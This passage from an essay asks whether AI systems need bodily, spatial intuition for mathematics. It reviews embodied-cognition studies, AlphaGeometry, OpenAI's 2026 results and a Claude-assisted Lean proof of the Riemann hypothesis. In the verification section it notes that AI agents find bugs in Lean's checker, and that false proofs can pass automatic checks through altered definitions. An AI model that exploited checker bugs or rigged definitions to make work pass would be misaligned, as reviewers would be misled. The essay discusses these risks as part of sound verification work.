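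In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this experiment in 18 laboratories and analysed data from 1,278 people. Glenberg also took part. Native English speakers took an average of 1,935 milliseconds to begin moving, whether or not the directions matched.

Morey and colleagues caution that other evidence for a role of movement in language, including brain imaging, does not depend on this effect. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* objects that the procedure was complicated and that, in almost every laboratory, the individual effects fell into a positive and a negative cluster, which an average near zero would hide. But *Sentence-based mental simulations* argues that even a real effect might come from the last words people heard, such as "to you", rather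 than from simulating the whole sentence.

The two failures weaken one explanation of why spatial training might help, which is that thinking about numbers automatically involves space or movement. They don't undermine the teaching trials, because those measured mathematical performance directly.

### From pupils to mathematicians and machines

Spatial training probably causes a modest improvement in pupils' mathematics, at least on material related to the training. It is much harder to say what this implies for research mathematicians. According to *The role of spatial training in supporting mathematics achievement*, most studies of whether spatial training carries over to mathematics involve pre-school and elementary children, and they have not explained how the training helps. Research mathematicians have had decades to develop other methods, and may already have as much spatial skill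 as they can use.

Everyone in these trials, including the control groups, had a body, so the trials measure only the benefit of slightly more spatial experience. The disadvantage of having no spatial experience could be much larger than 0.28 standard deviations, or close to zero if a learner can get what it needs from symbols.

Whether these results apply to AI models depends on why the training helps people. If it helps them hold information in mind, it may matter little to a model that writes out its steps. Learning to prefer rules that fit the structure of space could help a model more, unless it has already learned that preference from text. Comparing matched models with and without spatial training would be a more direct test.

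## Which open problems AI systems have solved, by field

If discovery requires bodily intuition, AI systems should do worse in geometry, where experience of space ought to help most, than in algebra or combinatorics (the study of finite arrangements and how to count them). Since 2024 they have solved enough problems in all three fields to test this roughly. The early evidence comes from competition problems, whose answers people already knew. In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems.

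### Geometry as a list of facts

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, comes close to being a geometer trained only on symbols. Take the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. A system of this kind can prove it as follows:

1. The problem arrives as statements about named points. The given fact is AB = AC, and the goal is that the angles at B and C are equal.
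2. A deduction engine applies a fixed set of geometrical rules to the known facts, adds each conclusion to the list and starts again. It also solves simple equations between lengths and between angles.
3. If the engine runs out of new conclusions before it reaches the goal, a language model adds something to the figure. Here it might write that D is the midpoint of BC.
4. The engine resumes. BD = CD, AB = AC, and AD belongs to both of the triangles ABD and ACD, so these triangles have the same three sides. Their angles therefore match, and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

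A person would usually look at the figure to choose the extra point. AlphaGeometry's language model learned to choose it from about 100 million artificial theorems. A program made these by generating random figures, running the deduction engine to derive whatever it could, and tracing each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Whenever a proof needed a point that the theorem did not mention, it gave the model an example of a useful extra point. The model was not trained on geometry books, so it could not pick up spatial intuition from people's descriptions of figures, although people did write the engine's rules. The software also stored the points' coordinates to check such things as whether three points lie on a line, but the language model worked only with text.

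Google DeepMind tested its systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and compared them with the average gold medallist.

| System | Problems in the test | Solved | Average gold medallist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 30 | 14 | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | 30 | 25 | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | 50 | 27 | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 (2025) | 50 | 42 | 40.9 |

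The language model's learned judgement raised the score on the smaller test from 14 to 25. That test included only problems that could be stated in the system's formal language, whereas the larger one covered Olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024 more fully. AlphaGeometry 2 had a richer language, but six of the 50 problems still could not be stated in it. It solved all but two of the other 44. A version that also received an image of the figure solved no more Olympiad problems on its own than the version without images.

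At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved the two algebra problems and the number theory problem. Together they earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They failed on both combinatorics problems, which the prediction would not lead us to expect. But one of those problems was about a snail that has to cross a board with hidden monsters on it. In 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, and both missed the one about covering a grid with rectangular tiles. Many people would naturally picture the snail and the tiles, so a problem's official subject is a poor guide to how much spatial imagery it calls for.

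These are too few problems to establish a pattern, and Olympiad geometry is unusually well suited to symbolic methods. It uses a small vocabulary of points, lines and circles, and a modest set of rules is enough to prove many theorems. A system could master it and still struggle in parts of geometry that nobody has formalized as neatly.

### More points than anyone could draw

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane. OpenAI (2026) calls it one of the best-known questions in combinatorial geometry.

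A square grid of n points has about 2n pairs at distance 1, because each point has four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points. Some longer distances give more pairs. Because 1² + 2² = 5, each point has eight neighbours at distance √5, such as the one reached by going 1 across and 2 up. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point has 16 neighbours at distance √65, which makes about 8n pairs if we ignore the edges of the grid. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1. So to find a grid with many pairs at distance 1, we can look for a number that is the sum of two squares in many ways.

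Points can have more neighbours in larger grids, but the number per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model disproved this by showing that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs (Computational Complexity, 2026). The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that ε can be 0.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

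With that value, the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds even the 2n of the simplest grid only when n is above about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody could have noticed the advantage by drawing points.

The construction comes from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. *OpenAI's internal model discovers new math*, by natural20, outlines it for lay readers. The construction starts with a highly symmetric structure, uses the symmetries to produce many pairs of points whose difference has size one, and projects the result onto the plane. Number theorists already knew much of this technique, but specialists in this kind of geometry had not realised that it could disprove the conjecture.

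OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, according to a statement that Human Progress quotes. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gives AI systems more credit, saying they can try all the known methods and also "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

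The prediction does badly in geometry, since a famous geometry problem was among the first major open problems AI solved. But the model did not have to picture the plane better than people do, because the solution came from number theory. The case also reflects poorly on human spatial intuition. natural20 thinks experts' sense of which approaches were promising had misled them, because many of them believed Erdős. However, their belief may have come from decades of failed attempts rather than from picturing the problem.

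### Waves and needles

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. A wave that comes to a focus can be extremely concentrated at one instant, but the conjecture limits how concentrated it can be on average over a stretch of time.

A circular ripple shrinking towards its centre is a simple example. Suppose it starts as a thin ring of radius 1 and keeps the same thickness throughout. Its energy, roughly height² × area, stays constant. The area shrinks in proportion to the radius r, so the height must grow as 1/√r. To measure focusing, mathematicians use a higher power of the height, which gives more weight to the peaks. With the fourth power, the total over the ring is proportional to

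(1/√r)⁴ × r = 1/r.

When the ring has shrunk to a radius of 0.001, this measure is 1,000 times its starting value. But the ripple moves inwards at a constant speed, so it spends little time near the centre, and the average of 1/r between 0.001 and 1 is only about 7. Roughly, the conjecture says that no wave can have a much higher average than this, however it is arranged at the start, and that something similar holds in every number of dimensions.

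A Kakeya set contains a segment of length 1 in every direction. A disc of diameter 1 is an example, but some Kakeya sets in the plane have zero area. The Kakeya conjecture, as the mathematician Larry Guth states it, is that every Kakeya set in n-dimensional space still has dimension n. Dimension describes how the number of small boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. With boxes of side 0.001, a segment of length 1 takes about 1,000 boxes and a unit square takes about 1,000². A Kakeya set in the plane takes almost as many as the square, even if its area is zero.

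Needles are relevant to waves because a wave can consist of narrow beams travelling in different directions. If needles pointing in many directions could overlap too much, beams along those needles would stay concentrated for too long, which would contradict local smoothing.

Mathematicians had already solved parts of both problems. Roy Davies proved the Kakeya conjecture in the plane, and Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing there in 2019. Wang and Joshua Zahl then proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. The OpenAI model proved local smoothing in all dimensions, and with it the Kakeya conjecture. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), the proof relies on a new auxiliary partial differential equation, which relates rates of change in space and time. The model produced its proof in ordinary mathematical prose on 18 October and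 in Lean the next day.

A finished proof doesn't show how its author found the key idea, so we can't tell whether the model used anything like a picture of beams and needles. People can't directly picture needles in more than three dimensions, so lacking a body may be less of a disadvantage there than in a problem about knots or folded paper.

### Colours, codes and computation

AI systems have had equally striking successes far from geometry. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each of many variables takes one of k colours. Each rule links two variables so that the colour of either determines the colour of the other. If every rule can be satisfied, it is easy to find a solution by choosing a colour for one variable, following the rules to all the others, and starting again with a different colour if this leads to a contradiction.

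The method fails when even a few rules have to be broken, because a single wrong rule can make every later step wrong. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold together from puzzles in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The conjecture also covers any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

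An OpenAI model proved this, and a Lean version accompanies the proof. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimization problems, the result rules out an efficient method that does even slightly better than a standard one. He also quotes the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written, but said it invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing down information, so that a few random checks can reveal errors. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses the half-space code, which she considers natural. A half-space is everything on one side of a plane, so she may have been drawn to a more geometrical route than the model took.

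In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented results in fields ranging from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. One of them concerns a party where every pair of people is joined by a line in one of k colours. The problem is to find how many people can attend without any three forming a triangle in a single colour.

Two copies of a party with no such triangle can be combined by drawing all the lines between them in a new colour. Each extra colour therefore doubles the possible size, which gives 2^k people. A pentagon with red sides and blue diagonals also has no triangle in one colour. Replacing each of its corners with a whole party multiplies the size by 5 and uses two new colours, so each colour multiplies the size by about 2.24 instead of 2. OpenAI's model proved that the possible size grows faster than 3^k, 100^k or any other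 fixed number raised to the power k.

The table lists some of the best-known results of 2026. "Disproof" means a counterexample or some other argument that a conjecture is false.

| Problem | Field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Discrete geometry | Disproof |
| Jacobian conjecture | Algebraic geometry | Disproof |
| Are all groups sofic? | Group theory | First example of one that is not |
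| Triangles in k colours | Combinatorics | New construction |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Computer science | Proof |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Computer science | Disproof |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | Analysis, with geometric content | Proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Number theory | Proof |

(The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map given by polynomials stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, then polynomials can also undo it. A sofic group is one that rearrangements of finite sets can imitate as closely as one likes.)

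Three of the eight problems have some geometric content, though one of them, the Jacobian conjecture, is largely algebra. This list of famous successes shows no lag in geometry, but it is a poor way to detect one because it omits every problem on which the same models failed.

### The October batch

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 does come with a figure for the number of attempts. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, it consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, and OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The base rate is therefore

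372 / 4,000 = 9.3%.

This counts partial progress as success. OpenAI considered about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) fully solved, or 5.9% of those tried. About 156 of the 372 (42%) had complete Lean proofs, or 3.9% of those tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, which hardly changes the figures.

The model made progress on 9% of the problems it tried, which is a very high rate by human standards for problems that experts had left open. The other problems may still be within its reach, since each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing on average. The rate also depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chooses. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. For the August results, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeats a rumour that the company tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a rate of 2%.

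To test the prediction about geometry, we would need a separate success rate for each field, but the figure of 4,000 problems covers all fields together. Sorting the 372 successes by field would not give us those rates unless we also knew how many problems each field contained. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 were geometrical. At the overall rate, the model should have succeeded on about 37 of them, give or take 12 by chance. Only 20 successes would then suggest that the model does worse in geometry, while 30 could be due to chance. But if only 200 of the problems were geometrical, 20 successes would be slightly more than expected. Even a clear shortfall could mean that OpenAI had picked harder problems in geometry than in other fields.

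### A nose for progress

The mathematician Timothy Gowers divides problems by the kind of search they require, which may be more useful than dividing them by field. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), he observed that language models had solved their most famous problems almost entirely by finding examples or counterexamples. They could also prove difficult general statements, but their best theorems were not as strong as their best counterexamples.

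Gowers doubts that the logical form of a problem explains this, because proving a general statement also involves looking for things that exist, such as an intermediate claim that would complete the argument. He suggests instead that models do well where broad knowledge and many attempts help. Experts often told him that an AI proof had amazed them at first, but that on closer inspection a suitable specialist could have found the approach with a small hint.

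He lists eight ways of looking for an example. Trying standard examples one after another should suit a model, and so should picking an object at random and proving that it probably works. Other methods require a sense of whether the search is making progress. One is to start proving that an almost unspecified object has the right properties, and fill in its details as the proof requires them. Another is to work out why a guess failed and correct it.

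Gowers calls this sense a "nose". In the earlier example of a ten-step proof with a hundred options at each step, a solver who could always narrow the options to four would have about a million paths to try instead of 10²⁰. A fast computer can make up for a weaker nose when a proof is short, but the number of extra paths it has to try grows with every step.

When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, its replies often claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one, but after five such reductions he could see no obvious progress. He gives two reasons why a good sense of which ideas are promising might not appear automatically as models grow. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training text contains few examples of people giving up on a bad idea. Also, a model that can do a lot of brute-force search has less need to learn to work without it.

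Neither reason has anything to do with having a body. The nose Gowers describes is learned judgement, which he says mathematicians acquire largely by doing mathematics. A model could get the same kind of practice from reinforcement learning, and Gowers suggests penalising it for exploring too many dead ends. He expected models to improve quickly and did not say there was anything they would never do. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticises other coverage for portraying him as a sceptic despite this.

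His observation about counterexamples was out of date within two months. Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples, and the Unique Games Conjecture and local smoothing are major general theorems. His suggestion about the nose is harder to check, because a finished proof does not show how many bad ideas came before it.

Other mathematicians disagree about how original the AI proofs are. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, sorts the advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The second category is so broad that it would also include a great deal of good human mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The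 October batch used this trick and two papers that build on it to solve two problems that Sauer thought could not be farther apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

Sauer's example supports both sides. The model was applying a known technique, Sauer's own trick. But it found that a technique for handling curved spaces would work in two very different places, and people often attribute that kind of insight to geometrical intuition. Daniel Litt, quoted by Nature, says nobody knows what makes a human mathematician good at mathematics, which makes it hard to say what machines lack.

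### Who chose the problems, and what the models had seen

Some fields have more open problems than others. In OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures that dlscience collected from recent research papers, combinatorics has the most, followed by number theory and algebraic geometry. A model equally good at every field would therefore solve more problems in combinatorics if it attempted problems without regard to field.

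AI is often used on Erdős's problems, which adds to the imbalance. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone in AI* reports that a website catalogues about 1,000 of them. About 380 had solutions by September 2025, and people, AI systems or both together solved roughly 50 more in early 2026. In another Scientific American article, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of these problems stand alone and have few wider implications. Solutions to the obscure ones can go unnoticed for years, and a model may find one in an old paper instead of solving the problem itself. A field with many such problems will therefore look easier for AI than it is.

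A fixed set of problems avoids some of this, because it records failures as well as successes. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains one, and its *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that new flagship models get the same tools and a limit of one million tokens for each attempt. But a program first checks each answer, which favours problems whose answers a program can check, such as a particular graph or a formula. Only some geometrical questions have answers of that kind.

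Human direction seems to matter less than it did. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all the October results from a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained. People also chose the questions and had long before supplied the definitions in them, which Bessis considers the hardest part of mathematics. In the unit-distance problem, for example, Erdős had already decided that the distances between points were worth counting.

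The models' training is the most serious confound. OpenAI's leading models are multimodal and were also trained on what geometers wrote about their pictures, so their success with unit distances and Kakeya sets is weak evidence about symbol-only training. AlphaGeometry's language model learned only from artificial theorems, but the system solved competition problems in a part of geometry that people had already reduced to rules.

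## The Riemann hypothesis proof as a single case

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is easier to examine than a list of solved problems, which leaves out how each solution came about. Alpöge has described which ideas came from him and which from Claude, and many people have since checked, shortened and begun to explain the proof.

### The hypothesis as a walk

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For an ordinary number s above 1, it is the sum

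ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This value also equals the product of one factor for each prime, 1/(1 − 1/2^s) × 1/(1 − 1/3^s) × 1/(1 − 1/5^s) × …, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Facts about the zeta function are therefore also facts about the primes.

In 1859 Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s = σ + it, which are points in a plane with horizontal position σ and vertical position t. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) pictures each term of the sum as an arrow. Arrow n has length 1/n^σ, and its direction depends on t × ln n. The original sum settles on a value only if σ is above 1. If σ is between 0 and 1, reversing every second arrow gives the sum 1/1^s − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − …, which is zero at the same points in that strip as Riemann's extended function.

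Now imagine walking along these arrows, placed tip to tail. For most choices of σ and t, the walk closes in on a point some distance from where it began. A zero of the function is a choice for which the walk closes in on its own starting point. The Riemann hypothesis says that within the strip this happens only when σ = 1/2, so that the arrows have lengths 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. The first example has t ≈ 14.13. (Outside the strip the only zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call trivial.)

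The zeros determine how far the primes differ from their expected frequency. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. If every zero in the strip has σ = 1/2, the error for primes up to x grows roughly like √x. A zero at σ = 3/4 would eventually cause errors of roughly x^(3/4), which is a thousand times as large as √x when x is a trillion. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

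A person could imagine following the walk, or even follow it on foot, and still not know why it never returns for any other σ.

### A weaker result in August

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the share of zeros in the strip known to lie on the line σ = 1/2 from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner asked again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement, such as "keep going".

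The result combined several existing lines of research. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery derived facts about the zeros by assuming that the hypothesis is true. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Claude removed the assumption using an inequality from algebra. By a simpler inequality of the same kind, if a list of numbers has sum T and their squares have sum Q, at least T²/Q of the numbers are not zero. For example, if T = 10 and Q = 12.5, at least eight are not zero. Information about primes gives similar totals for the zeta function, so a proof can show that many zeros lie on the line without locating any of them.

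This result was not two-thirds of a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American quotes the mathematician James Maynard as saying that "there is no pathway" from these methods to the full result, and Anthropic did not expect one either. Even proving that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not rule out exceptions. If 1,000 of the first million zeros were off the line, and a million of the first trillion, and this pattern continued, the share on the line would approach 100% while the number of exceptions kept growing.

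But the August result is in one way better evidence on the necessity claim than the full proof, because no mathematician steered Claude towards it. Anthropic mathematicians Alpöge and Ralph Furman examined the argument afterwards.

### Who supplied the ideas in November

The full proof used a different approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's announcement and says its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

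The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 600 has at most 600 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 60 solutions.

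We can detect a repeated zero of a polynomial by differentiating. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative 2(x − 3) are both zero at x = 3. But there is no comparable way to differentiate the number 7, so the original hypothesis, which concerns whole numbers, needed a substitute for repeated zeros.

Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided them to the corresponding setting for the real problem. The substitute there was the theta lift, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. The proof applies many theta lifts in a chain. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested using √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge thinks this suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of others like it. Near the end, he writes, "Claude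 far outpaced me". He also admits that he has little command of some of the theory involved.

This account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. His memories were fresher than Hadamard's, which were fifty years old. He describes an analogy between polynomials and whole numbers and a sense of which setting was worth exploring, but he doesn't mention seeing or feeling anything on the way to the proof. His sense of which setting to explore may have depended on spatial imagery he didn't report, or it may have been learned, purely algebraic judgement.

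Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

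### Four checks

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, without a paper. The Lean community blog based its verdict on four criteria from a post published on 12 November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement is correct. It came from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
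3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The fourth check needed several programs because a checker can have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura, says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in Lean's core checker, and Lean's developers had to deal with such flaws twice in August. They have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision, so one piece of Claude's work was checking another. But nanoda, an independently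 written checker, also accepted the whole Riemann hypothesis proof, in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker bug unless someone asked it to.

No program can carry out the first check, because it concerns what the symbols mean. These are the parts of the formal statement:

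| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 or another trivial zero, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then σ, the real part of s, is 1/2. |

Each part could be wrong without causing an error message. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so `1 / 2` would be 0 if the last line were about natural numbers. Here it is one half, because the real part of s is a real number. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function becomes infinite at that point, but Lean requires a function to have a value even there.

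A wrong definition would do more damage. Suppose a file defined its own `riemannZeta` to always equal 1. That function has no zeros, so the hypothesis would be trivially true of it, and every checker would rightly accept a very short proof. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built small examples of such tricks, including false proofs that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of them passed every automatic check, and only reading the definitions exposed them.

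This danger was small in Alpöge's case, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib well before anyone had a proof. According to Xena, nobody has yet systematically applied such tests to the Lean code in OpenAI's October release.

Lean therefore depends on people to link `riemannZeta` to the function Riemann studied. This resembles Harnad's grounding problem, but solving it here doesn't require a body. People compare the definition with the textbook formula and confirm that it implies known facts, such as ζ(2) = π²/6. A learner without senses could make the same checks.

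### Why the first version was so long

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 229 times shorter. They also posted a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that the compact version proves exactly the same theorems and had passed all his checks by the next day.

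Much of the proof's original length seems to have come from haste, and partly from a joke, so it may not show that Claude had no feeling for the problem and ground through every case. Alpöge first said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that it was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He explained that since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, he had tried to make the proof as long as he could, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary.

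Machine-written formal code can also be very long when the mathematics is already well understood. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, but people had found and explained the argument decades earlier, so a lack of mathematical insight can't be the main reason for its length.

The short version proves the theorem in less than 1% of the original lines, but it doesn't show why the original was so much longer. If Sernau and his colleagues mainly removed repetition, the first version already contained the good ideas. If they found simpler arguments, the first version lacked something that a mathematician with better intuition might have seen. Rubinstein describes the new version as a rewriting of the old one, which suggests that the main argument is the same. Claude also helped shorten the proof, so whatever the first version lacked was not something that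 only people could supply.

### A correct proof that nobody could explain

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that a few days after the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The checks had established that the hypothesis follows from the axioms, but had not produced an explanation that a person could hold in mind.

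In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that millions of lines of code shouldn't be called a proof. In their view, a proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without trusting anyone, because each of them could in principle go through it alone. It can do this only if people can understand and share it. The code doesn't meet this condition, so anyone who accepts the theorem because of it is relying on testimony from programs rather than people.

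De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians already trust one another's results outside their own fields. Few people who use a famous theorem have worked through its proof. The Lean proof is also more open to inspection than most testimony, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. By De Toffoli and Duede's definition, the same argument could become a proof once somebody explains it, without any change in its logic. The two sides disagree about what mathematicians should want from a proof, and neither needs to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

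A small example in Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, shows what a merely correct proof can leave out. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². We can prove this by multiplying out both sides of

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Every step is easy to check, but the formula seems to come from nowhere. The second proof uses complex numbers. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b², which is called the norm of a + bi. Swapping i for −i leaves the rules of arithmetic unchanged, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. In the example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and taking norms gives 5 × 13 = 65. Avigad says the second proof usually brings an "aha moment".

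The second proof is more satisfying because it uses a symmetry, and the symmetry is algebraic. A reader may picture the plane flipping over, but the argument doesn't require it. So even if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis lacks an explanation that satisfies people, the missing explanation need not involve bodily intuition.

Avigad proposes to treat understanding as a set of abilities, whether a student, a community or a neural network has them. On this view, we can test whether someone understands a proof by seeing what else they can do with it. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the extension still assumes three published theorems. If so, Axiom was applying the argument to new cases while mathematicians were still trying to explain it. But Alpöge had predicted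 this extension in his announcement, so the new cases were fairly close to those the method was built for.

Before this proof appeared, Tao already expected proofs to become plentiful. According to McBurnett's summary of *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. By this he means explaining, refereeing and publishing a result, and finally finding "its right proof rather than its first proof", which he considers the most valuable step. He also calls AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because models tend to explain trivial points at length and pass quickly over interesting ones.

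Kish Bar-On and Friedman made a related prediction in February. They argued from three earlier cases that AI does not eliminate intuition, but that people will rely on it more after a result exists, when they interpret, reconstruct and criticise what a machine has found. The Riemann proof only partly fits this prediction. People are now reconstructing the proof, but Alpöge says he also used his intuition beforehand, to choose where Claude should look.

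Buzzard's remark may not stay true for long, because the reconstruction is going quickly, with a lot of help from AI. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements that it doesn't fully prove. McBurnett also lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account in which Jimmie Adriazola identifies the steps taken on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the proof.

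### One success and no comparison

If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude contributed many decisive ideas to the proof, which refutes the claim that only someone who has seen, touched and moved through the world can contribute such an idea to a major discovery. The case does not refute the weaker claim that someone with a body has to take part somewhere. Alpöge chose the direction, Stepanov and others had supplied the methods, and people wrote most of the text from which Claude learned mathematics. Claude can also process images, so the case does not test training on symbols alone.

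Selection bias is less of a worry here than with the other famous results of 2026. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to suit it, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test that mattered. Still, it is one problem, and Claude had failed at it in August.

We cannot measure a generalization gap from a single proof, and we have no similar learner with bodily experience to compare with Claude. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page attempt at the same theorem without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found that it depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo is not a close comparison because he and Claude differed in almost everything that could affect the outcome, including how much they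 had read, how many ideas they could try in a day and who was helping them.

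## Experiments that compare models trained with and without images

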